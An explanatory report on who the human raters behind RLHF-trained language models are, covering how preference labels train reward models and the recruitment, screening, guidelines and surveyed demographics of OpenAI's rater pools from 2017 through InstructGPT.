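# Who the human raters behind preference-trained language models are

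## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. The people who judge the answers are variously called labelers, annotators, contractors, trainers or tutors. In this report, a "rater" is anyone whose judgments of model outputs are used to train or test a model, and a "rater pool" is everyone whose judgments went into one dataset or one model.

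Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then runs on into what look like scraps of web pages, including a note about a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences and stops.

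The usual method of training a language model on human ratings has three stages and comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT model. In the first stage, a contractor takes a request, such as one for a story about a wise frog, and writes a good reply. Engineers then train the model to imitate these replies, called demonstrations, so it picks up the writers' phrasing and manners quite directly.

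Writing good answers is slow. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So in the next stage, raters only choose between answers.

### What a rater sees

In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm leaving medical school to train as a baker. How do I tell my parents?" A rater sees this prompt and two answers from the model. Answer A says the decision is the user's to make, and suggests picking a calm evening, stating the decision plainly and not getting drawn into an argument. Answer B suggests talking to the parents before deciding, since they have probably given up a lot to get their child this far, and asking what worries them most.

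After reading the developer's written guidelines on what counts as a good output, the rater reads two answers and picks one. The details vary by developer. InstructGPT's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked yes-or-no boxes such as "gives harmful advice" and "expresses moral judgment", and then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale running from one answer to the other with no middle, so raters had to favor one. Other developers use a five-point scale that allows a tie.

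Most of that gradation never reaches the model because, as Lambert notes, developers usually reduce the scale to a binary signal before training. A rater who leans slightly towards A and a rater who finds B appalling leave the same record, "A over B", which is called a preference label. The label only ranks one answer above the other, and both may be poor or factually wrong.

The rater also knows nothing about the person who asked. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. With the would-be baker, a rater can only draw on her own life to infer whether the parents are paying, whether the user lives with them, and how much say parents have in such things where the user comes from.

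### From labels to a score

The reward model turns labels into a number. It is itself a language model, except that engineers have replaced its last layer so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer together. Training consists in making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible over all the labels:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert traces the formula to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. The first answer's score minus the second's is the log odds that a rater will prefer the first answer.

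Suppose the half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives a 69% chance that the rater chooses A. If she does, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If she chooses B, the gap in the formula becomes −0.8, σ comes to 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The size of the push on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the answer she did not choose, so choosing A widens the gap with a push of 0.31, while choosing B narrows it with a push of 0.69.

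If ten raters label the same pair and seven prefer A, the pushes cancel out when σ(gap) equals 0.7, which happens at a gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85. The trained reward model therefore scores A somewhat higher than B.

A ranking of several answers yields many such pairs. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, all from one person in one sitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model soon overfitted when trained on these pairs as if they were separate data points, so they processed each ranking as a unit and averaged the loss over its pairs.

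The last stage, reinforcement learning, needs no raters. The chatbot writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score well, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty for straying from the model that had learned from the demonstrations:

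r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the chatbot now gives to answer y, and π₀ the probability that it gave before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI set β at 0.02. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was therefore loses about 0.05 points, which is little next to the 0.8 that separates the two answers to the baker. OpenAI ran 256,000 rounds of this, with the reward model in the rater's place every time. Developers can then collect fresh labels on the improved chatbot and go round again. Some leave out the reward model altogether and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization, but it relies on the same labels.

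A model can also replace the rater a step earlier, by producing the labels. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10 per prompt and a model's label less than a cent, and says that AI feedback eventually became the default. But according to Lambert, the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some later research favours sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of human and AI labels used for the latest models.

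### What the formula leaves out

The reward model's score depends only on the prompt x and the answer y, with no term for the rater. Labels from a retired teacher in Ohio and a student in Dhaka go into the same sum with the same weight. The 2024 paper *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* states the assumption behind this, that all raters share a single underlying reward function.

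The ten raters could have split seven to three for different reasons. Perhaps all ten were torn, and each would pick A seven times out of ten. Or perhaps seven would always pick A because they believe adults should decide such things for themselves, and three would always pick B because they believe families should. Either way, the gap settles at 0.85 and the chatbot moves towards A, because the reward model does not distinguish hesitant raters from a pool with a settled minority.

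Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule under which an answer's rank depends on how often it beats the alternatives. RLHF therefore averages over disagreement by counting votes, without weighing how strongly raters prefer one answer to another.

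Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of them lose one point of satisfaction when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain ten (the points are invented), mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points. But four out of five labels favour the answer without the grant, so the gap between the learned scores for mentioning it and omitting it settles at log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

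Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model does rank answers by their average value when disagreement is only noise, distributed the same way across all the answers. They also concede that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But they proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can recover the average in every case. How much harm the missing term does therefore depends on whether raters disagree by mistake or because they hold different views, and judging that requires some knowledge of the pool.

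In practice, a reward model may not reflect disagreement among raters. By the formula, a pair of responses that raters disagree on should end up with a small gap between its scores. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted similar gaps whether raters agreed or disagreed, even after training on every individual label and not just the majority's. Many pairs also have only one rater. This was true of most of InstructGPT's comparisons, to save money, so a question like the baker's would have gone to whichever rater happened to receive it.

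Researchers have proposed reward models of the form r(x, y, z), where z represents something about the rater that the model infers from a batch of that rater's labels. This requires a record of which labels came from the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that doesn't need this record and outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. It can flag contested answers, but *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that it cannot link one person's labels to each other.

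Developers who publish anything on the matter often report an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. For the ten raters above it would be 53%, since 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, which is barely better than the 50% expected from coin tosses. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. A pool of raters would produce that figure if every comparison split it 84 to 16, or if the raters were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and tossed coins on the rest. These two cases would raise rather different concerns, but the agreement rate alone can't distinguish them.

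A high rate of agreement among raters is not necessarily good. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a rater might have: applying the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, giving evidence about some fact, or deciding with some authority as a representative of the public. Agreement is a sensible check on the first job, and on the second when the fact is objective. If raters are meant to represent a divided population, high agreement would be a reason to suspect the sample.

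### Who shapes the labels

Raters follow guidelines written by researchers at the developer, who also answer their questions about edge cases. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same rater could rank the same two answers differently at each stage. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives an idea of how much instructions can matter. They trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged one half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the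 harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The two halves also contain different conversations, so the difference can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

Users write many of the prompts whose answers raters judge. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models, whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Over 96% of the data was in English. Raters wrote about a fifth of the prompts in the reward model's training data, and topics that neither they nor the customers raised got no labels.

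Vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit, manage and pay raters on a developer's behalf. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and may deliver labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. The developer and vendor agree on the guidelines, but the vendor largely decides which raters are available. A developer can narrow the choice with a screening test, a trial task that determines which applicants join the pool. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, partly by checking how often applicants agreed with its own researchers, so the researchers' taste influenced the data a second time, through the selection of raters.

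### Nationality, location, language and ethnicity

Published descriptions of rater pools tend to conflate nationality, location, native language and ethnicity. For example, a rater with a Kenyan passport might live in Manchester, having grown up speaking Gikuyu and done all her schooling in English. None of these facts settles her ethnicity. A table headed "country" might list her under Kenya or the United Kingdom. A vendor advertising fluent English speakers would include her, but might not if it advertised native speakers.

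A rater's location largely determines what she earns and which labour law protects her. Her native language affects which phrasings sound natural to her, while her nationality and ethnicity may affect what she takes for granted about politics or hears as an insult. Even careful authors blur these distinctions. OpenAI's survey of the InstructGPT raters asked about nationality and ethnicity in separate questions, and the published results include no question on residence or first language. Yet Ouyang and colleagues describe the raters in their main text as mostly English-speaking people "living in the United States or Southeast Asia". OpenAI may well have known this from its vendors, but the published survey results don't show it.

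## The first contractor pools, 2017 to 2021

Researchers tried preference training on short video clips before they tried it on chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted to teach simulated robots to walk and software agents to play Atari games without giving them a score to aim for. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a reward model on the answers.

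Contractors made most of the comparisons. Those working on the robot tasks were unfamiliar with the simulations and the algorithm. They read a description of one or two sentences, then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. Each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

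The contractors dealt directly with the researchers. They signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, and messaged "@tom" on Slack (presumably Tom Brown, a co-author) if they ran out of clips. Christiano and colleagues thanked four of them by name, along with "other contractors", but did not publish how many there were, how the team found them or where they lived. The pool was small enough for one person to affect the results. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned unevenly because one contractor strayed from the usual labelling schedule.

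The authors did some of the rating themselves. One of them judged two of the robot tasks because time was short, and authors did all the labelling for behaviours that had no ready-made score, including a backflip that Hopper learned from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Who did the rating probably mattered little, since almost anyone can see whether a robot is moving to the right. The reward model's formula included an assumed 10% chance that a rater answered at random, so the predicted probability of either choice never exceeded 95%.

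### Labels through Scale AI

Two years later OpenAI moved to text, where the right answer is harder to see. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had raters pick either the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations of a book passage. Raters also picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article. Scale AI collected the ratings. OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four options, and Scale's software sent back a number from 0 to 3 showing which one the raters chose.

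Scale also ran the quality control. It first taught the task to a few trusted raters, using OpenAI's short guidelines. It then mixed items on which several of them had agreed into the work it sent to freelancers, and dropped the freelancers who did badly on those items. A freelancer therefore kept the job mainly by agreeing with Scale's trusted raters, with only an occasional check against labels from the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues published no headcount, location or pay for any of these people.

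After the experiments, two authors labelled 100 of the same comparisons for each of two tasks. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit summaries, two authors agreed 61% of the time, an author and a rater 38%, and two raters 46%. On cheerful continuations, the figures were 62%, 44% and 38%. (Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% in their main text as the agreement between authors and raters, but their appendix, which breaks down every pairing, lists those figures for pairs of raters.) On summaries, the raters agreed with one another more than with the researchers, which may reflect a shared habit, although the margin of error on the authors' figures was about five points either way.

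The raters may have favored copied text. After training on 60,000 labels, the summarizing models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied unchanged, to the human-written summary.

The guidelines told raters to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so raters who favored them may just have been following instructions. But Ziegler and colleagues thought this could not explain why raters so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They noted that checking for copying is quick, so a rater who mostly did that could work fast. They concluded that the raters had judged something other than the quality the researchers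 meant, and that poor data was probably what limited their results.

OpenAI's researchers partly blamed their own set-up. They had collected labels while the model was still training, with at least 1,000 requests always waiting, so some of a poor worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time Scale spotted the worker. They planned to collect labels in batches from then on. They also called it "perilous" to test a model on the same people who had trained it, since the model may only have learned their quirks. They admitted that honest raters, themselves included, found it hard to choose among four flawed summaries.

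One mishap from the project shows how far apart the two groups were. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the model for the text raters liked least. The guidelines told raters to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model was soon writing only that, even when continuing innocent passages. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the line.

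### OpenAI trains its own raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch. They defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. The raters were doing the first of Coyne's three jobs, applying the developer's judgment on the developer's behalf.

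The researchers hired and trained their own pool of raters because they would have had less control over who rated and how on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone who signs up can do small tasks for a few cents each. They recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. They also built their own website, which gave each rater a profile and could show different raters different comparisons.

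Recruits began with paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they received immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which weakened the incentive to rush. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each one meant, without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who had already read the post would miss.

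The researchers monitored the raters throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of the questions assigned to each rater came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare raters with one another, and they sometimes did the task themselves to compare each rater's choices with their own. They answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. They also fired the lowest performers. Most batches included a fixed type of comparison so that a shift in the answers would reveal any drift in the raters' standards, which held roughly steady.

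On the comparisons that the researchers had checked most heavily, raters agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These raters chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50% and the figures are not directly comparable with those of 2019. It is fairer to compare how far each pool got from chance towards the researchers' level of agreement with each other. On Reddit summaries, Scale's freelancers got about a third of the way, and the trained pool got all the way.

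*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents this hands-on approach as a response to the mismatch found in 2019. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from training the raters, because Stiennon and colleagues also used bigger models, cleaned up the Reddit posts and switched to collecting labels in batches. Leaving out the labels of raters who agreed less often with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

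The clearest sign that training changed the raters' judgment is how they rated copied text. In 2019, Scale's raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, OpenAI's trained raters rated this kind of copying poorly on Reddit posts, though the two sets of posts were not identical.

On news articles, the trained raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. This time the researchers read a sample of the judgments, along with the raters' explanations, and mostly agreed with them. Many of the human-written summaries left out a key point, often because their writers assumed readers had already seen the headline. So at least some of what looked like laziness in the 2019 raters may have been a fair judgment of bad summaries.

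### The first demographic table

Stiennon and colleagues also gave their raters an optional, anonymous survey, which 21 of them answered. The results appear to be the first demographic table a developer published on the raters behind a preference-trained language model.

| Question | Share of answers | Number of people (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female 61.9%, male 38.1% | 13, 8 |
| Nationality | American 45%, Filipino 30%; South African, Serbian, British, Turkish and Indian 5% each | 9, 6; 1 each |
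| Ethnicity (largest groups) | White 42.9%, Southeast Asian 23.8% | 9, 5 |
| Age | Twenties 42.9%, thirties and forties 23.8% each, fifties 9.5% | 9; 5 each; 2 |
| Highest education | High school 14.3%, undergraduate degree 57.1%, master's 23.3%, doctorate 4.8% | 3, 12, 5, 1 |

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reported its raters' demographics more with future models in mind than summaries. The researchers argued that the people who give feedback reinforce a model's behaviour, and that on more complex tasks people may disagree about what that behaviour should be. They concluded that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. They described their own pool as covering a range of backgrounds but leaning White and American.

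Only 21 people answered the survey. One seems to have skipped the nationality question, because its percentages are all multiples of five, which fits 20 answers but not 21. Six respondents were Filipino nationals but only five called themselves Southeast Asian, so even in this group nationality is an imperfect guide to ethnicity. Stiennon and colleagues did not give the size of the pool, but they thanked 36 contractors by name, so 21 answers would cover at most 58% of it. Each respondent also counts once, however many pairs they labelled.

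The Americans and the Filipinos may have chosen differently, since about two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, a subject on which upbringing might matter. In one published example, a bride worries about offending her future mother-in-law. OpenAI released the comparisons, almost 65,000 in total, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can match its answers to the labels and find out.

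### WebGPT

OpenAI's next pool had a much slower task than the 2017 contractors, who had spent a few seconds on each pair. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors wrote about 6,200 demonstrations, at around 15 minutes each, and made about 21,500 comparisons, at around 10 minutes each.

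Nakano and colleagues first hired freelancers from Upwork, then expanded through a vendor, Surge AI. Ten Upwork contractors produced about 25% of the data, and 46 from Surge produced about 75%. Based on the reported average times, the work took roughly 5,100 hours, an average of about 90 hours per person, although five people did around half of it.

Applicants went through a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. Every rater completed about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also done. Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. OpenAI again paid by the hour, at a rate it did not publish. Because the work was difficult, the contractors were generally highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree. Nakano and colleagues did not report the contractors' nationality, age or gender.

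Raters' education could matter in this task. They judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge, without researching the answers independently, and what counts as common knowledge depends on the reader. Nakano and colleagues wrote guidelines on which sources to trust and said they did not expect everyone to agree.

They did survey the contractors, but only about the job. Most respondents said that they enjoyed the work and that the pay was fair, while a significant minority found the work repetitive. People who had dropped out during or soon after the trial did not get the survey, which probably made the results more positive. One question asked whether contractors had found any shortcuts for doing the task, information that would have been useful to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019.

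### Trained raters and ordinary readers

Between 2019 and 2021, then, OpenAI replaced freelancers it could not see with a few dozen people whom it trained, paid by the hour and talked to. In some respects this was a return to 2017, when contractors could message a researcher directly. (Ziegler and colleagues did not report whether Scale's freelancers had earned by the task or by the hour.)

Close contact keeps raters from misunderstanding what the researchers want, but it also makes them less like other people. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with the most upvoted answers on Reddit, they worried that their detailed criteria might not match those of real users, so they hired new contractors who had never seen the guidelines and gave them only brief instructions. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

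Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But they wrote that where people disagree about how a model should behave, the researchers' own labels are probably not the right standard, and developers should hire raters from the groups affected. Their own screening, however, kept the applicants who agreed with the researchers. For its next model, InstructGPT, OpenAI kept both the screening and the close contact with raters, but Ouyang and colleagues were now collecting judgments on requests of almost every kind, some on controversial subjects.

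## The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge the answers that trained InstructGPT, the immediate predecessor of ChatGPT. Some came through Upwork and others through Scale AI, both of which OpenAI had used for its summarizing models in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because they wanted to stay in close touch with people who did the task full-time. They thanked 39 raters by name at the end of the paper. (The list has 40 entries, but one name appears twice.)

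Some requests touched on sensitive subjects, so OpenAI looked for raters who could spot harmful answers and understood what different demographic groups would want.

### The screening test

The researchers compared applicants on four measures. They put together a set of prompts and answers and marked the sensitive ones, meaning those likely to stir strong negative feelings because the text was, for example, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. They then checked how often each applicant marked the same ones. They also had applicants rank several answers to customers' prompts and compared those rankings with their own. The cut-off on both measures was 75% agreement, though the researchers applied it loosely. Applicants then wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6.

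Finally, they asked applicants, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" They wanted a team that could recognize language offensive to many different groups, but they wrote that they could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so they asked what applicants felt able to judge. An American who had taught in Manila could have listed Filipinos, even though a Filipino applicant who was unsure of her own judgment might have listed no group at all. The researchers acknowledged that this measure was subjective and that their final selection, made from anonymized records, was too.

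Applicants to work on InstructGPT had to agree with OpenAI's researchers about 75% of the time. That was a demanding bar, since the researchers had agreed with one another only 73% of the time when they compared summaries in 2020, though the tasks were different. The researchers also decided what counted as sensitive, so an applicant who saw nothing remarkable in a political passage that the researchers found inflammatory would have lost marks.

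Stiennon and colleagues had recommended hiring members of the groups a model will affect. InstructGPT's researchers instead screened for people who could predict how those groups would react. In Coyne's terms, such raters give evidence about other people's reactions and do not represent those people. That can work if the predictions are good, but the researchers compared applicants' judgments only with the researchers' own, never with those of the groups.

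### Rankings and guidelines

Raters scored each of the four to nine answers to a prompt, then ranked them. The on-screen instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but OpenAI dropped the ties before training the reward model. If a rater thought the two replies to the would-be baker were equally good, that judgment was not used in training.

The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. At 6 to 36 pairs each, that makes between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But one person produced all the pairs for a prompt in a single ranking, so the number of separate judgments was much closer to 33,000. Split evenly among 40 people, that is about 830 rankings each, though Ouyang and colleagues did not publish how many each person did.

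The raters had even more influence on the first stage of training, in which the model imitates written replies. They wrote both the prompt and the reply for 11,295 of the 12,725 training examples, or 89%. There were fewer distinct instructions than examples, because the researchers made several examples from one instruction by swapping in different sample questions and answers. OpenAI had asked for these prompts because it needed instructions to get started, and customers rarely sent them to the original GPT-3.

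Most of what the raters judged was not obviously political. Requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data. Raters marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, 7.7% as asking for opinions and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. If the 6.9% held across the whole training set, about 2,300 prompts would contain sensitive content, which is a lot for 40 people to judge. A rater's background might also affect judgments that aren't obviously political, such as which tone she prefers in an advertisement.

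The researchers rewrote the guidelines during the project as they changed what they wanted to measure and found passages that confused people. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluations. It defines a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention in clear language without rambling. Such an answer also shouldn't use "football" to mean American football or assume that "the president" is the American one. A truthful answer does not mislead, even by being vague. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should point out that she didn't.

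Under these guidelines, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. Raters were to make an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as therapy, loans, or medical or legal advice. A rater might be unsure, for example, whether advice on breaking bad news to one's parents comes close to therapy. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

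Raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data. Ouyang and colleagues explained that prioritizing harmlessness would have forced them to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. They thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

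The researchers also suspected that their own instructions had led InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they thought the reward model had picked up the raters' resulting preference for hedging. Entirely different raters given the same instructions might have produced the same habit.

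### The survey

OpenAI sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 answered. The percentages below are all that OpenAI published on the pool's demographics, and the numbers of people are inferred from them.

| Question | Share of answers | Number of people (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male 50.0%, female 44.4%, nonbinary or other 5.6% | 9, 8, 1 |
| Ethnicity | Southeast Asian 52.6%, White/Caucasian 31.6%, Latinx 15.8%, Black/of African descent 10.5%, East Asian 5.3%, Middle Eastern 0%, Indigenous/Native American/Alaskan Native 0% | 10, 6, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
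| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each | 4, 4, 3; 1 each |
| Age (largest groups first) | 25–34 47.4%, 18–24 26.3%; 35–44 and 45–54 10.5% each; 55–64 5.3%; nobody 65 or over | 9, 5; 2 each; 1; 0 |
| Highest education | Less than high school 0%, high school 10.5%, undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8%, doctorate 0% | 0, 2, 10, 7, 0 |

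The figures for age and education fit 19 answers, while those for gender and nationality fit 18, so one person probably skipped each of the latter two questions. If so, "22% Filipino" means four people, and OpenAI must have rounded one person in 18 (5.6%) down to 5%. The ethnicity figures add up to 115.8%, or 22 answers from 19 people, so respondents could evidently choose more than one ethnicity.

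The survey sample is too small to show much about the whole pool. If there were 40 raters, 21 did not answer the survey and one respondent skipped the nationality question, which leaves 22 with no recorded nationality. The share of Filipinos could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 22 were Filipino, to 65%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the survey.

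The ethnicity figure is the easiest to misread. Ten people chose "Southeast Asian", the most common answer, but four people were Filipino, the only Southeast Asian nationality in the table. One person skipped the nationality question, so at least five of the ten had a nationality from outside the region. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian option, so the four Bangladeshis and one Indian may have picked the closest label. With the four Filipinos, they would account for nine of the ten.

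Only seven of the 18 people who answered (39%) were American or Southeast Asian by nationality, although Ouyang and colleagues describe the pool as mostly from the US or Southeast Asia. Including the Bangladeshis brings the total to 11, a majority.

Some later papers claim more than the survey supports. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what AI companies publish about their training, describes the raters as based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the US (17%). But the 53% refers to ethnicity and the 17% to nationality, and neither measures location. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers. In the survey, they were eight of 18 respondents (44%), and the survey covered only one project.

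People rely on the survey so heavily because there is little other evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose culture and values the method reflects, uses it as the available evidence on ChatGPT because OpenAI discloses few details. Chalkidis found no further information about raters in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models.

Three of the 18 respondents to the InstructGPT survey were American, compared with nine of the 20 who seem to have given a nationality in OpenAI's 2020 survey. Of the 19 InstructGPT respondents, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a degree. The table doesn't include native language, politics or religion, although a rater's political or religious views could affect how she judges an answer about abortion, for example.

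In a second survey, about the job itself, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair and the other two were neutral. All 19 found the instructions clear, and six found the work repetitive. As in the WebGPT survey, the unhappiest raters may be missing from the results.

Ouyang and colleagues did not publish what the contractors were paid. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, later reported that contractors working on ChatGPT earned from $15 an hour, without benefits. Techzine's *'OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour'* attributed that figure to NBC News. One contractor in the newspaper's report, Alexej Savreux, has the same name as a rater thanked in the InstructGPT paper, but the report does not show what OpenAI paid for that earlier work.

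### Would other raters have chosen differently?

OpenAI tried to check whether InstructGPT had learned only these contractors' tastes by hiring a second group of raters from the same vendors, without requiring the screening test. These held-out raters produced no training labels.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the training raters agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the held-out raters 77.3 ± 1.3%. The gap is surprising, because the training raters were selected for agreeing with the researchers, so one would expect them to agree more with one another. The researchers did not explain it. One possible reason is that the held-out raters only judged models in evaluations, where some answers came from much weaker models and the choice was easier. If so, the two figures are not comparable. Either way, high agreement within a group doesn't show whether the group would agree with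 anyone outside it.

The researchers then tested how well reward models predicted the choices of new raters. They divided the training raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for the left-out raters.

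The small drop suggests that the reward model had not just memorized individual raters' quirks. It doesn't show that the raters' backgrounds were unimportant, because each group probably contained a similar mix of people. Suppose 10 of the 40 raters always side with the would-be baker's parents, the other 30 always side with the baker, and each of the five groups has two of the 10. A reward model trained on any four groups learns to side with the baker. It predicts 75% of choices correctly, both among the raters it trained on and in the group left out. The test would find no gap, even though the reward model was always wrong about the 10 raters who side with the parents.

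A more revealing test would have been to train on raters from some countries and test on raters from others, or to split the raters by politics or education. OpenAI could not have used the survey to do this because it was anonymous.

The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training raters did. In OpenAI's main comparison, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The held-out raters had not been screened for sharing the researchers' taste, so their preferences are a somewhat better test than the five groups.

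But GPT-3 is a very weak baseline. In an example chosen for the paper, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with ideas for other stories, while InstructGPT starts writing the requested one. Almost anyone would prefer InstructGPT's response, whatever their nationality or politics. The comparison shows that people like a model that follows instructions, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would agree with its answers on a contested subject.

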